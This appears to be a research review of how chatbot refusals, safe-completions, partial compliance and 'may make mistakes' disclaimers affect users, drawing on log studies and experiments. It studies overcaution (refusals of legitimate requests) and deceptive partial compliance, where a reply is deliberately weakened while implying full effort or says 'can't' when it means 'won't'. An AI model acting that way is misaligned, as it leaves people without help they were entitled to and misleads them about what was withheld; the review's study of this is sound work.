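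OpenAI changed what it rewarded in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned to judge whether a request was malicious, then either answer fully or refuse. This worked badly for requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The older o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

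The new method scores the reply instead of guessing the user's intent:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, detailed instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer with useful alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to help as far as it safely can. Helpfulness includes good alternatives and clear reasons for refusing, so a reply can score high without giving people exactly what they asked for.

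OpenAI also had people compare the models' replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of replies without knowing which model had written which. In a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training, reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. GPT-5 beat o3 on helpfulness by 56 to 32 percent, but those models differ in many other ways.

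The safety ratings suggest that the extra helpfulness did not come from giving away dangerous details. But the comparison tests a whole training method, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better wording and how much from giving people more information. The reviewers were also judging replies to other people's requests, so they could see which reply would be more useful, but they had not just been refused something they wanted.

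### Whether partial compliance is honest

The main objection to partial compliance is that it hides the refusal, so a person who gets a vague reply may not realize a fuller answer exists. For example, a teacher who asks about experiments with household chemicals could take a vague reply to mean there are no particular hazards. After a plain refusal, the teacher would at least know to look in a textbook.

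Satisfaction ratings are a poor way to detect this problem, since people can't object to an omission they haven't noticed. Participants rated partial compliance as the most transparent kind of refusal, slightly above refusals that gave a reason. They sensed that it fell short of a full answer, which they rated 1.3 points higher for compliance, but nothing in the reply indicated that the shortfall was deliberate. People may also come to dislike such replies once they realize information is being withheld, as did one user who told Tang and colleagues that she found them "camouflaged."

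Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Claude should not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is the best it can do. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

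Arena voters punished refusals that cited technical limits less than those that cited ethics, so a company that trained a chatbot on such votes might end up with one that says it can't do something when it really won't. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* compares this to a parent falsely telling a toddler that there are no more raisins. The parent is the author, who concedes only that the lie may have been wrong.

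Partial compliance is not always deceptive, since every answer omits something. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, counts withholding as deceptive only if the evidence points to an attempt to create or preserve "a materially false impression." A chatbot that describes car thieves' methods only in broad terms hasn't necessarily misled anyone. But this defense doesn't apply well to the replies that Zheng and colleagues tested, because they designed those replies to look like compliance.

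A more convincing answer to the objection is to keep the general information and admit what is missing, as GPT-5 does in its reply to the pyrotechnics request. It says it can't give detailed instructions because they could enable harm. It then refers the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offers to draft a list of specifications to request from suppliers.

It is unclear how much this openness reduces goodwill. In the vignette study, participants rated their satisfaction 1.3 points lower with redirection, which openly declines, than with partial compliance. But redirection also moved people toward a related, safer topic, so the lower rating may reflect the change of topic as well as the open refusal. In the Arena, replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27 percent of comparisons with normal answers, compared with 4 percent for ethical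 refusals. But some of those replies left nothing out, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness either. A cleaner experiment would give people the same general answer with and without a sentence stating what it leaves out.

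## What users do after a refusal

In the public chat logs that Kireyev studied, most people whose risky opening request was refused sent nothing more in that conversation, but most of them would also have left after an answer. To measure the refusal's effect, researchers have to estimate how many would have stayed if the chatbot had helped them, because no log records that. Earlier research mostly collected ratings and votes instead. Kireyev's RAW method, the natural experiment described earlier, addresses the problem directly.

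### How RAW works

The GPT-4-Turbo logs contain an example of the chance variation that RAW depends on. Ten conversations open with an identically worded request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotizes her cousin to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once.

RAW treats each conversation as one observation. The treatment, T, is 1 if the chatbot's first reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. (An AI model reads the reply and decides which.) The outcome, Y, is 1 if the user then sends another message and 0 if not. That would be the third message in the conversation, after the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply. The effect of a refusal is

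E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. E stands for the average, and the condition T = 1 limits it to conversations in which the chatbot refused. The log records Y(1) for these conversations, but the method has to estimate Y(0). An effect of −10 percentage points means that out of every 100 users who were refused, 10 fewer wrote again than would have if the chatbot had answered.

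The estimate comes from similar prompts that the same model answered. Kireyev first drops prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scores as practically risk-free, because refusals are concentrated among the rest. Software then converts each remaining prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so paraphrases get nearly the same numbers.

Kireyev matches each refused prompt with an answered one that is close to it in both meaning and risk score, then compares how often the two groups of users wrote again. Matching on risk score alone wasn't enough, because it paired a request for Python code to "destroy world" with a multiple-choice question about a facial nerve. Someone who types the first is probably amusing themselves and may leave after any reply, whereas a student with an exam question may well have another one.

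Matching throws away refused prompts that have no close partner. Kireyev's main results therefore come from a doubly robust estimate, which uses every conversation and combines two statistical models. One predicts from the prompt how likely the user is to write again after an answer. The other predicts how likely the chatbot is to refuse. The calculation then has two steps:

1. For each refused conversation, take what the user did and subtract the predicted chance of another message after an answer. In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations the prediction was 29 percent. The user left, so the result is 0 − 0.29 = −0.29.
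2. Check the same predictions against conversations in which the chatbot did answer, and correct for the errors. In the answered *Encanto* conversation the prediction was 37 percent, and this user left too, so the prediction was 0.37 too high. Errors count for more on prompts that the chatbot was likely to refuse. Here the chance of refusal was about even, which gives a weight of about 1, so the correction adds 0.37 back to the total.

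Adding up these figures over all 36,410 conversations and dividing by the number of refusals gives −13.4 points for this version of GPT-4-Turbo. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, with enough data, the result is right if either of the two models is right.

RAW depends on refusals being partly random, and there is outside evidence that they are. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, repeating each prompt at several temperatures, which control how random the wording is. At the temperature WildChat used, between 13 and 24 percent of prompts drew different kinds of reply (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across five runs. But the instability was concentrated in borderline requests. By Larsen's criterion, 89 percent of prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

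RAW cannot measure the effect of refusing a request that a model always refuses, because there are no answered conversations to compare with. Such requests probably include many of the most dangerous. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of its risky prompts, and Kireyev could not get a precise estimate for that model.

### How many people leave because of a refusal

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in the LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat datasets. Four of the models appear in both, which makes 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

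The table shows the seven. The percentages are rounded and follow from the effects and error thresholds that Kireyev publishes.

| Model and conversations | Would have written again after an answer | Wrote again after a refusal | Effect in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | 27% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
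| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, ordinary traffic | 18% | 11% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 22% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, extra risky prompts | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |

When the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused a request, about 83 of every 100 users left, but about 66 would have left even if it had answered. The refusal accounts for the other 17, and it halves the number who continue, from about 34 to about 17.

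The raw data for Koala-13b overstate how much refusals discourage users from writing again. About 29 percent of users wrote again after Koala answered a risky prompt, compared with about 8 percent after it refused, a gap of 21 points. But Kireyev estimates that only about 11 percent of the users Koala refused would have written again if it had answered, so the adjusted gap is 3 points.

Adjustment doesn't always shrink the estimated drop in users writing again after a refusal. In the raw data for the extra risky prompts sent to GPT-4o-mini, users were about 2 percentage points more likely to write again after a refusal. After adjustment, they were about 5 points less likely to, though the interval for the adjusted estimate includes zero.

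A result of "no distinguishable effect" can also mean different things. Koala's interval is consistent with a loss of 6 points. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the group, is very narrow (−0.7 to +0.3), but only about 2 percent of the users concerned would have written again after an answer, so refusals could have driven almost nobody away. I would not take this as a sign that newer refusals are easier to accept.

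The larger losses are fairly robust. When a second AI model labeled the refusals, the three GPT-4 versions in the table still showed significant losses of 7 to 14 points. Vicuna-13b's loss fell from 7.1 points to 1.8, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Kireyev also calculated that in four of the seven cells, a hidden influence would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal within matched pairs to overturn the matched comparison.

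GPT-4o appears twice in the table because Kireyev measured it on two groups of WildChat users. One estimate covers the risky prompts in a sample of ordinary traffic, and the other covers a larger sample gathered for its risky prompts. The losses were 7.6 and 2.9 points, even though the model version and website were the same and the collection periods overlapped. Kireyev concludes that the size of the loss depends partly on who the users are, and advises companies to measure it on their own logs.

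That is plausible, but the two GPT-4o figures only weakly support it. If the samples are independent, the interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.5 to 10 points, which includes zero. The second group was also less likely to continue after any kind of reply. In relative terms, refusals cut further messages by about 42 percent in the first group and 29 percent in the second, which is a smaller contrast than 7.6 against 2.9 points.

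The logs also contain a little evidence on wording. With the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, short refusals were followed by a drop of 16.6 points and long ones by a drop of 9.6. This fits with the better ratings people give to fuller refusals. But the intervals overlap, and the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of prompts.

These models date from 2023 to 2025, and the latest conversations are from July 2025. Chatbots have changed since then, partly by giving more safe partial answers where they once refused outright. RAW labels every reply as either a refusal or a non-refusal, so it would need finer labels to measure how people respond to partial answers.

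### What people write when they stay

A user who writes again after a refusal may not have accepted it. Kireyev had an AI model classify 3,046 messages that followed refusals and 2,000 that followed answers. The table leaves out messages with no text.

| The user's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to get around the model's rules, or escalates | 19.5% | 6.5% |
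| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains about the reply | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The first row is higher after answers because it includes ordinary follow-ups, such as asking for a longer version. After a refusal, 78 percent of the messages are retries or escalation. Kireyev calls this "renewed pressure on the refused request" and argues that the measured losses therefore understate the loss of satisfied users.

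A simple count of further messages can be misleading. With GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make people 8.2 percentage points more likely to write again, but 41 percent of the follow-ups counted were blank. Here too, 78 percent of the follow-ups with text retried or escalated the request. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different internet addresses, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, so the increase seems to come from persistent users who kept resubmitting their requests. There may be no real increase, because the interval around the 8.2-point estimate runs from −5.9 to +22.2 once the analysis allows for the same people appearing many times.

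Still, many of the retries may be people rewording a request to correct a misunderstanding rather than to apply pressure. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs donated by 36 undergraduates and found both patience and irritation after ChatGPT said it couldn't do something. One student asked it to answer a job interview question about qualifications, and ChatGPT replied that it had none. The student then asked how to answer the question instead and got a usable outline. When ChatGPT told another student that it couldn't see the images in question, the student replied with an insult and left.

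In that study, replies stating a limitation were associated with less use of ChatGPT the following week, but also with a lower risk of abandoning it. The lower risk may have little to do with the replies themselves. Wrong answers, coding help and several other kinds of exchange were associated with a similarly low risk, perhaps because students who use ChatGPT heavily have more exchanges of every kind. The study's refusals were also for lack of ability, and safety refusals may affect people differently.

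Complaints are a poor measure of how many users a refusal has bothered. In Kireyev's sample, they were eight times as common after refusals as after answers, but most users left without saying anything. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same two datasets to examine which replies drew negative feedback. Fewer than 3 percent of those replies were refusals, about the same share as among replies chosen at random. A company that read only its complaints would conclude that users mind bad answers and hardly notice refusals.

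Praise can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise a model when it went along with an inappropriate request.

### Retries in new conversations

RAW counts users as lost if they don't write again in the same conversation, but they may open a new one. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) could follow people across conversations because they studied story requests, which many WildChat users revise repeatedly. They collected 275,635 story prompts, grouped those with similar wording, and linked each prompt to the earlier one it most resembled. In 94 percent of cases, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation.

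Models refused about 23 percent of the explicit story prompts and 2 percent of the others. After a model refused a sensitive prompt, 17 percent of the next prompts were the same text sent again within two hours. After a model answered, 8 percent were, presumably because people also resend a prompt to get another version of the story. For the average user, about 36 percent of the resends after a refusal were not refused.

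The 17 percent is a share of the prompts that followed a refusal, so it leaves out everyone who never came back. It also leaves out reworded requests, which is one reason it is so much lower than Kireyev's 78 percent. Neither number measures the proportion of all refused users who try again. But a single refusal does not always keep the content from the user, so a provider that reports the percentage of messages refused will overstate how often people end up without an answer.

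Deshmukh and colleagues also looked at when people first try to get around a model's rules. In 83 percent of the groups of linked prompts where this happened, the first attempt was in the first prompt. They conclude that people typically start with this strategy rather than turn to it after a refusal. This counts against the worry that refusals provoke ordinary users into trying to get around the rules.

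I think the 83 percent is probably too high. The method links prompts by the similarity of their opening text, so a heavily rewritten version of a refused prompt can look like the start of a separate story. A user may also have learned from refusals of earlier stories. In Kireyev's sample, attempts to get around the rules were three times as common after refusals as after answers. Refusals probably provoke some attempts, even if most users who make them had planned to from the start.

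A long chain of revisions is not good evidence that a user was struggling with refusals. Among people who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, explicit prompts led to 1.78 times as many linked prompts as other prompts did. When Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at stories that met no refusals, the ratio was still 1.54. Most of the extra persistence seems to reflect interest in the material.

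Given these findings, a loss in RAW may mean only that a conversation ended, and the user may not have given up or left the service. In RAW's three largest WildChat cells, 77 to 84 percent of the matched pairs came from a single internet address. In one such pair, GPT-4-Turbo received the same question twice in a month from the same address. The model refused once and answered once, and only the conversation with the answer continued. If the refusal came first, RAW recorded a departure by someone who soon returned with the same question and got an answer.

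### What silence after a refusal can mean

When a user never returns after a refusal, the reason is unknown. The person may have dropped a harmful aim, given up on a legitimate one, or taken the request somewhere else. They may also have only been testing the chatbot. People used the site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M largely to evaluate models, and someone who asks for code to destroy the world may just want to see how the chatbot responds, in which case a refusal satisfies them as well as any other answer.

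Refusals are meant to produce the first of these outcomes, but there is least evidence for it in the logs. It surely happens sometimes, since someone acting on impulse may lose interest when the first attempt fails, particularly if trying again takes effort. But I know of no log study that has followed people after a refusal to see whether they abandoned a plan. Many prompts in RAW's risky pool, such as the *Encanto* request, also describe nothing in the outside world that a refusal would prevent.

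There is better evidence that some legitimate requests go unmet. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists who tried out generative AI, the image generator DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbots, suggests how much people with innocent purposes can lose by leaving a conversation early. It gave 14 models 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student's question about imitation celebrity accounts, and scored the replies against a checklist of the harmless information the user needed.

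The first reply supplied between 11 and 38 percent of that information, depending on the model. The total rose to between 37 and 75 percent when the simulated user explained the purpose, and to between 15 and 50 percent when the user only objected, reworded the request or made small talk. Real people in this position who leave after the first reply miss most of what the chatbot would have given them, and the provider cannot tell them apart from people whom the refusal stopped.

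When users explained themselves, the highest harmfulness score in a conversation also rose for every model, although a longer conversation gives a model more chances to say something harmful. A chatbot can't check whether an explanation is true, so a retry, like silence, is ambiguous. The user may be a student clearing up a misunderstanding or someone who has invented a more convincing story.

A chatbot's logs don't record the requests that users take elsewhere. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), an experiment with AI tutors for programming, 20 of 132 students said, when asked, that they had used another chatbot during the study.

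A larger log would make the estimate of GPT-4's 17-point loss more precise, but it would not show whether those 17 people in every 100 were would-be blackmailers or novelists. Classifying the prompts more carefully would help only a little, because people with very different motives can type the same words. It is therefore a mistake to count every departure as a harm prevented or as a customer lost.

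Asking people what happened next is more promising. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system in which people submit their chatbot conversations with a note on how things turned out. One participant sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript suggested a problem, but the participant noted that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate. A similar note after a refusal could reveal that a novelist gave up on a scene or that a student found the answer in a textbook. This method would work less well for people with harmful aims, who have strong reasons to lie about them.

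## Disclaimers that an AI may be wrong

Unlike a refusal, a disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." still gives users the answer, so its value depends on whether it changes how they use that answer.

### From doubt to action

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who use AI to get something done, mainly through chatbots that answer on behalf of an organization, such as an airline or a hospital. The paper separates several steps that researchers often treat as one. Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that she can claim a discount after her trip. She may doubt the answer, and if she does, she may try to check it. The check may or may not turn up the real rule. She then decides whether to buy the ticket.

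Any of these steps can fail. She might check by asking the same chatbot again, or doubt the answer and book anyway because the flight is filling up. She might also reject the answer without learning what was wrong with it.

Most research measures only the last step, reliance. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine whether people relied on the AI. Six also examine checking, two examine doubt, and none examines both. When people's decisions change, researchers usually infer that people doubted or checked more. This is a problem for research on disclaimers, which can only work by making people doubt or check. If decisions don't change, researchers can't tell whether people overlooked the disclaimer or tried to check and failed, and the two problems need different remedies.

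Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Source links and descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, but the evidence is limited. In one experiment they cover, a message about AI's unreliability lowered people's trust in AI as a source, but false claims written by AI influenced them as much as before.

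### One disclaimer, two tasks

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured reliance on good and bad advice separately, which makes it particularly informative. On Prolific, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated by eye how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographs of jars. They answered each question alone, read advice attributed to ChatGPT, and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong half the time.

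One group saw the advice alone. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. A third saw the advice with highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The table shows the LSAT results only for cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice, because participants who already agreed with the advice could not switch to it.

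| Version of the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer did better than the two more elaborate designs. People who saw it followed less bad advice and at least as much good advice, and only this group's ratio was significantly better than the plain group's. The other two designs seemed to make people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

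On the jar task, people who saw the disclaimer moved their estimates significantly less toward the AI's, but they did not become significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Reliance, defined as moving more than halfway toward the AI's estimate, fell from 80 to 74 percent on good advice and from 61 to 53 percent on bad advice, though each difference on its own could be due to chance. None of the designs made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task. The LSAT result is promising but needs to be replicated, because it is only just significant, comes from two questions, and is one of a dozen comparisons between the disclaimer and plain advice.

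The experiment also couldn't test a disclaimer's main purpose, which is to get people to check an AI's answers elsewhere. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so a reminder to verify could only make them reconsider the AI's answers.

In this experiment, the disclaimer changed behavior on both tasks but did not significantly lower people's ratings of how accurate the advice seemed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior, although Blanchard and colleagues cite it as direct evidence of that.

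### When less reliance makes decisions worse

Many studies count it as a success when people accept fewer wrong answers. This is not enough, because a disclaimer can also make people reject right answers. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person who sees no disclaimer follows 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. If a disclaimer makes them a quarter less likely to follow any answer, they will follow 4 fewer wrong answers on average, but also 18 fewer right ones.

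| | Without disclaimer | With disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 72 | 54 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Answers set aside | 12 | 34 |
| Good decisions if the person guesses instead and is right half the time | 72 + 6 = 78 | 54 + 17 = 71 |
| Good decisions if the person looks up the truth instead | 72 + 12 = 84 | 54 + 34 = 88 |

The disclaimer stops the person from relying on four wrong answers, but also on 18 right ones. If they guess instead, they make seven more bad decisions than before. A study that recorded only the wrong answers would report that overreliance fell by a quarter. If the person instead does 22 more searches to check those answers, and finds the truth each time, the same drop in reliance leads to four fewer bad decisions than before.

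The value of a disclaimer depends heavily on whether people can check the answers they doubt. It also depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had the better estimate in 80 of every 100 disagreements over the jars, then at the rates Bo and colleagues measured, the disclaimer would make people miss out on about five good suggestions and avoid one or two bad ones. As a chatbot becomes more accurate, making people equally wary of everything it writes causes them to miss out on more good answers.

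Counting decisions has limits too, because some mistakes are more serious than others. Avoiding one wrong dose of medicine may be worth ignoring many correct recipes.

### Other tests of general notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the exact wording of ChatGPT's disclaimer on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 percent of the time without the disclaimer and 15.9 percent with it.

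The title claims more than the data support. The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from the notice cutting the odds of a changed diagnosis by about half to more than doubling them. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether changing a diagnosis was a mistake. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51 percent of the others. This hints at an effect at an earlier step, but the difference may also be due to chance.

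*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, comes closer to ordinary use. More than 900 people read a legal scenario and asked a working chatbot for advice, some after seeing a weak, medium or strong warning. None of the warnings significantly reduced trust or reliance, although the results for stronger wording were inconclusive. About a fifth of the participants had asked a chatbot for legal advice before the study, and most of those had acted on it.

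In Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues' *AI talking science*, 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with or without a disclaimer that its training data were uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. This preregistered and reasonably large experiment is decent evidence that one such disclaimer does little to change people's opinions, but it didn't measure what anyone did about sunscreen.

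A trial with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over had more positive results. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed participants screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about travel or services and one about sleep and tiredness. Half of them also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" below each answer, along with a note that the answer might be incomplete and was worth checking. This group reported a stronger intention to check (4.72 against 4.41 on a 7-point scale, or about half a standard deviation). Both groups reported about the same intention to rely on the answer.

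Yu and colleagues also recorded whether people opened a panel marked "source information." In the group with the extra elements, 42 percent opened it, compared with 27 percent of the others, but after adjustment the interval just includes no effect. This was a weak test of checking, because the panel held only a short neutral text and one group had already seen in the screenshots that source information could be expanded. Random assignment makes the rise in intention credible, but the design can't show which element caused it or whether anyone would have caught an error.

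An older and much smaller experiment found the clearest effect of a disclaimer on what people plan to do. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people asked four simulated voice assistants medication questions, such as what to take for a headache while on a blood thinner. All the advice was harmful if followed. After half of the answers, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor." People said they would contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with this disclaimer and in 4 of the 64 without it.

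Unlike ChatGPT's notice, this disclaimer came directly after the risky advice and named somebody better to ask. That difference may matter, because "check important info" leaves people to decide what is important and where to check it. However, Bickmore and colleagues recorded only what people said they would do, and across all the conditions, people still said they would follow the harmful advice in 42 percent of cases. Hearing the assistant repeat their question back in garbled form measurably lowered that number. The garbling was evidence that the particular answer was unreliable, and a standing disclaimer gives no such evidence.

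### Signs of honesty and repeated notices

A disclaimer could also raise trust if people take it as a sign that the company or the chatbot is honest. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that this happens. In Todkar's exploratory survey, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short passages about finance, medicine or AI, with disclaimers in different positions or none. In the open comments, some respondents took the disclaimers as signs of honesty, and one wrote that the AI seemed aware of its limitations, which made it more believable.

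The ratings do little to support this argument. Todkar asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. Those who saw no disclaimer answered 3.12 out of 5 on average, and those who saw one averaged between 3.23 and 3.40, depending on its position. The question doesn't measure influence well if people report a moderate influence from a disclaimer they never saw. The disclaimer on the AI passages also described them as "general information about AI systems," so readers may not have taken it as a comment on a chatbot's answers.

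The interviews by Bickmore and colleagues are better evidence that some people react this way, because the participants had just used assistants with and without the disclaimer. One liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer." Others thought it stated the obvious or was there to protect the company from lawsuits. One found the advice more credible without it. A disclaimer can therefore make an assistant seem more professional but its advice less certain, and a single trust rating would not separate these effects.

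Some of the same participants predicted that they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. Researchers call this habituation or warning fatigue, and studies of other products have found that people pay less attention to warnings on familiar ones. Todkar sees signs of it in the low ratings for disclaimers at the top of the AI passages (3.11, against 3.12 with no disclaimer). But each person took a single survey of about ten passages, and a difference of 0.01 doesn't show what months of exposure would do.

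None of these experiments followed people over weeks of seeing the same notice, so how fast a chatbot disclaimer loses its effect is unknown. It probably does lose effect, because a notice that appears with every answer can't help people tell wrong answers from right ones, and people who ignore it will usually come to no harm. The wording of the reminder that Bo and colleagues used was probably new to participants, which would make it more noticeable than a notice in daily use, so their experiment may overstate the effect of real notices. The trial with medical students may understate it, because even those assigned not to see ChatGPT's notice had probably seen it many times before.

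Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording of disclaimers within the conversation, or showing them only where errors are especially likely. The second idea would also address the problem in the invented example, because people would become warier of the answers that are more likely to be wrong. But the system would need to predict its own mistakes reasonably well.

### How often people question an answer

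Conversation logs give some idea of what people do outside experiments. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify replies to chatbot answers in WildChat and in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7 percent of these cases and carried on without doing so in the rest.

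This is more questioning than the worry about blind trust might suggest, but the figure is hard to interpret. It leaves out everyone who read the answer and didn't reply. Someone who looked the claim up elsewhere and found it correct would count as having carried on. The figure may also overstate checking, because it includes replies like "Are you sure?", which go back to the system that may have made the mistake. The answers also gave people little to check against. About 32 percent of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address.

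Users were more likely to ask for support for an answer, and to dispute it, when it contained a disclaimer. This doesn't show that disclaimers prompt scrutiny, because chatbots may hedge most on topics that people would question anyway. How often users questioned answers also varied widely, and in the most skeptical tenth of longer conversations they questioned at least 70 percent of them. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted writing help.

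*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar split between users, with some always checking a chatbot's answers and others never doing so. In the experiment, 199 people saw six obscure factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer.

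People who checked answers with another AI system tended to be more accurate, but people who checked by searching the web did not. Yazan and colleagues did not randomly assign these methods, so the people who chose each one may have differed in other ways. They also didn't test a disclaimer, but their findings suggest one reason a uniform disclaimer might achieve little: people who habitually check answers don't need it, and people who trust chatbots by default may not think it applies to the answer they are reading.

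### The loss of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared from chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, audited models released from 2022 to 2025. They asked each model 500 common patient questions three times and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for models released in 2022 to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

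The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3 percent to 16.5 percent with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5, so differences between companies don't fully explain the trend. The paper's separate figure for medical images, 1.05 percent in 2025, is harder to accept, because one of the four 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers with 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type. That would put the average across models at about 10 percent.

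Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through the programming interfaces that developers use, so their audit covers only what the models wrote and would miss a fixed notice on a chatbot's website. They also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, which makes a large difference to the results. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real messages from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97 percent of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. More urgent cases drew more urgent advice. xAI's Grok 3, which was in both audits, gave no disclaimers in the first but told patients to see a professional, or to do so urgently, in 89 percent of its answers in the second.

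The questions differed too. New symptoms are an obvious reason to see a doctor, while many of the questions in the first audit were about drug interactions or test results. But together, the audits suggest that models mostly stopped giving disclaimers about their own status and still often recommend a doctor.

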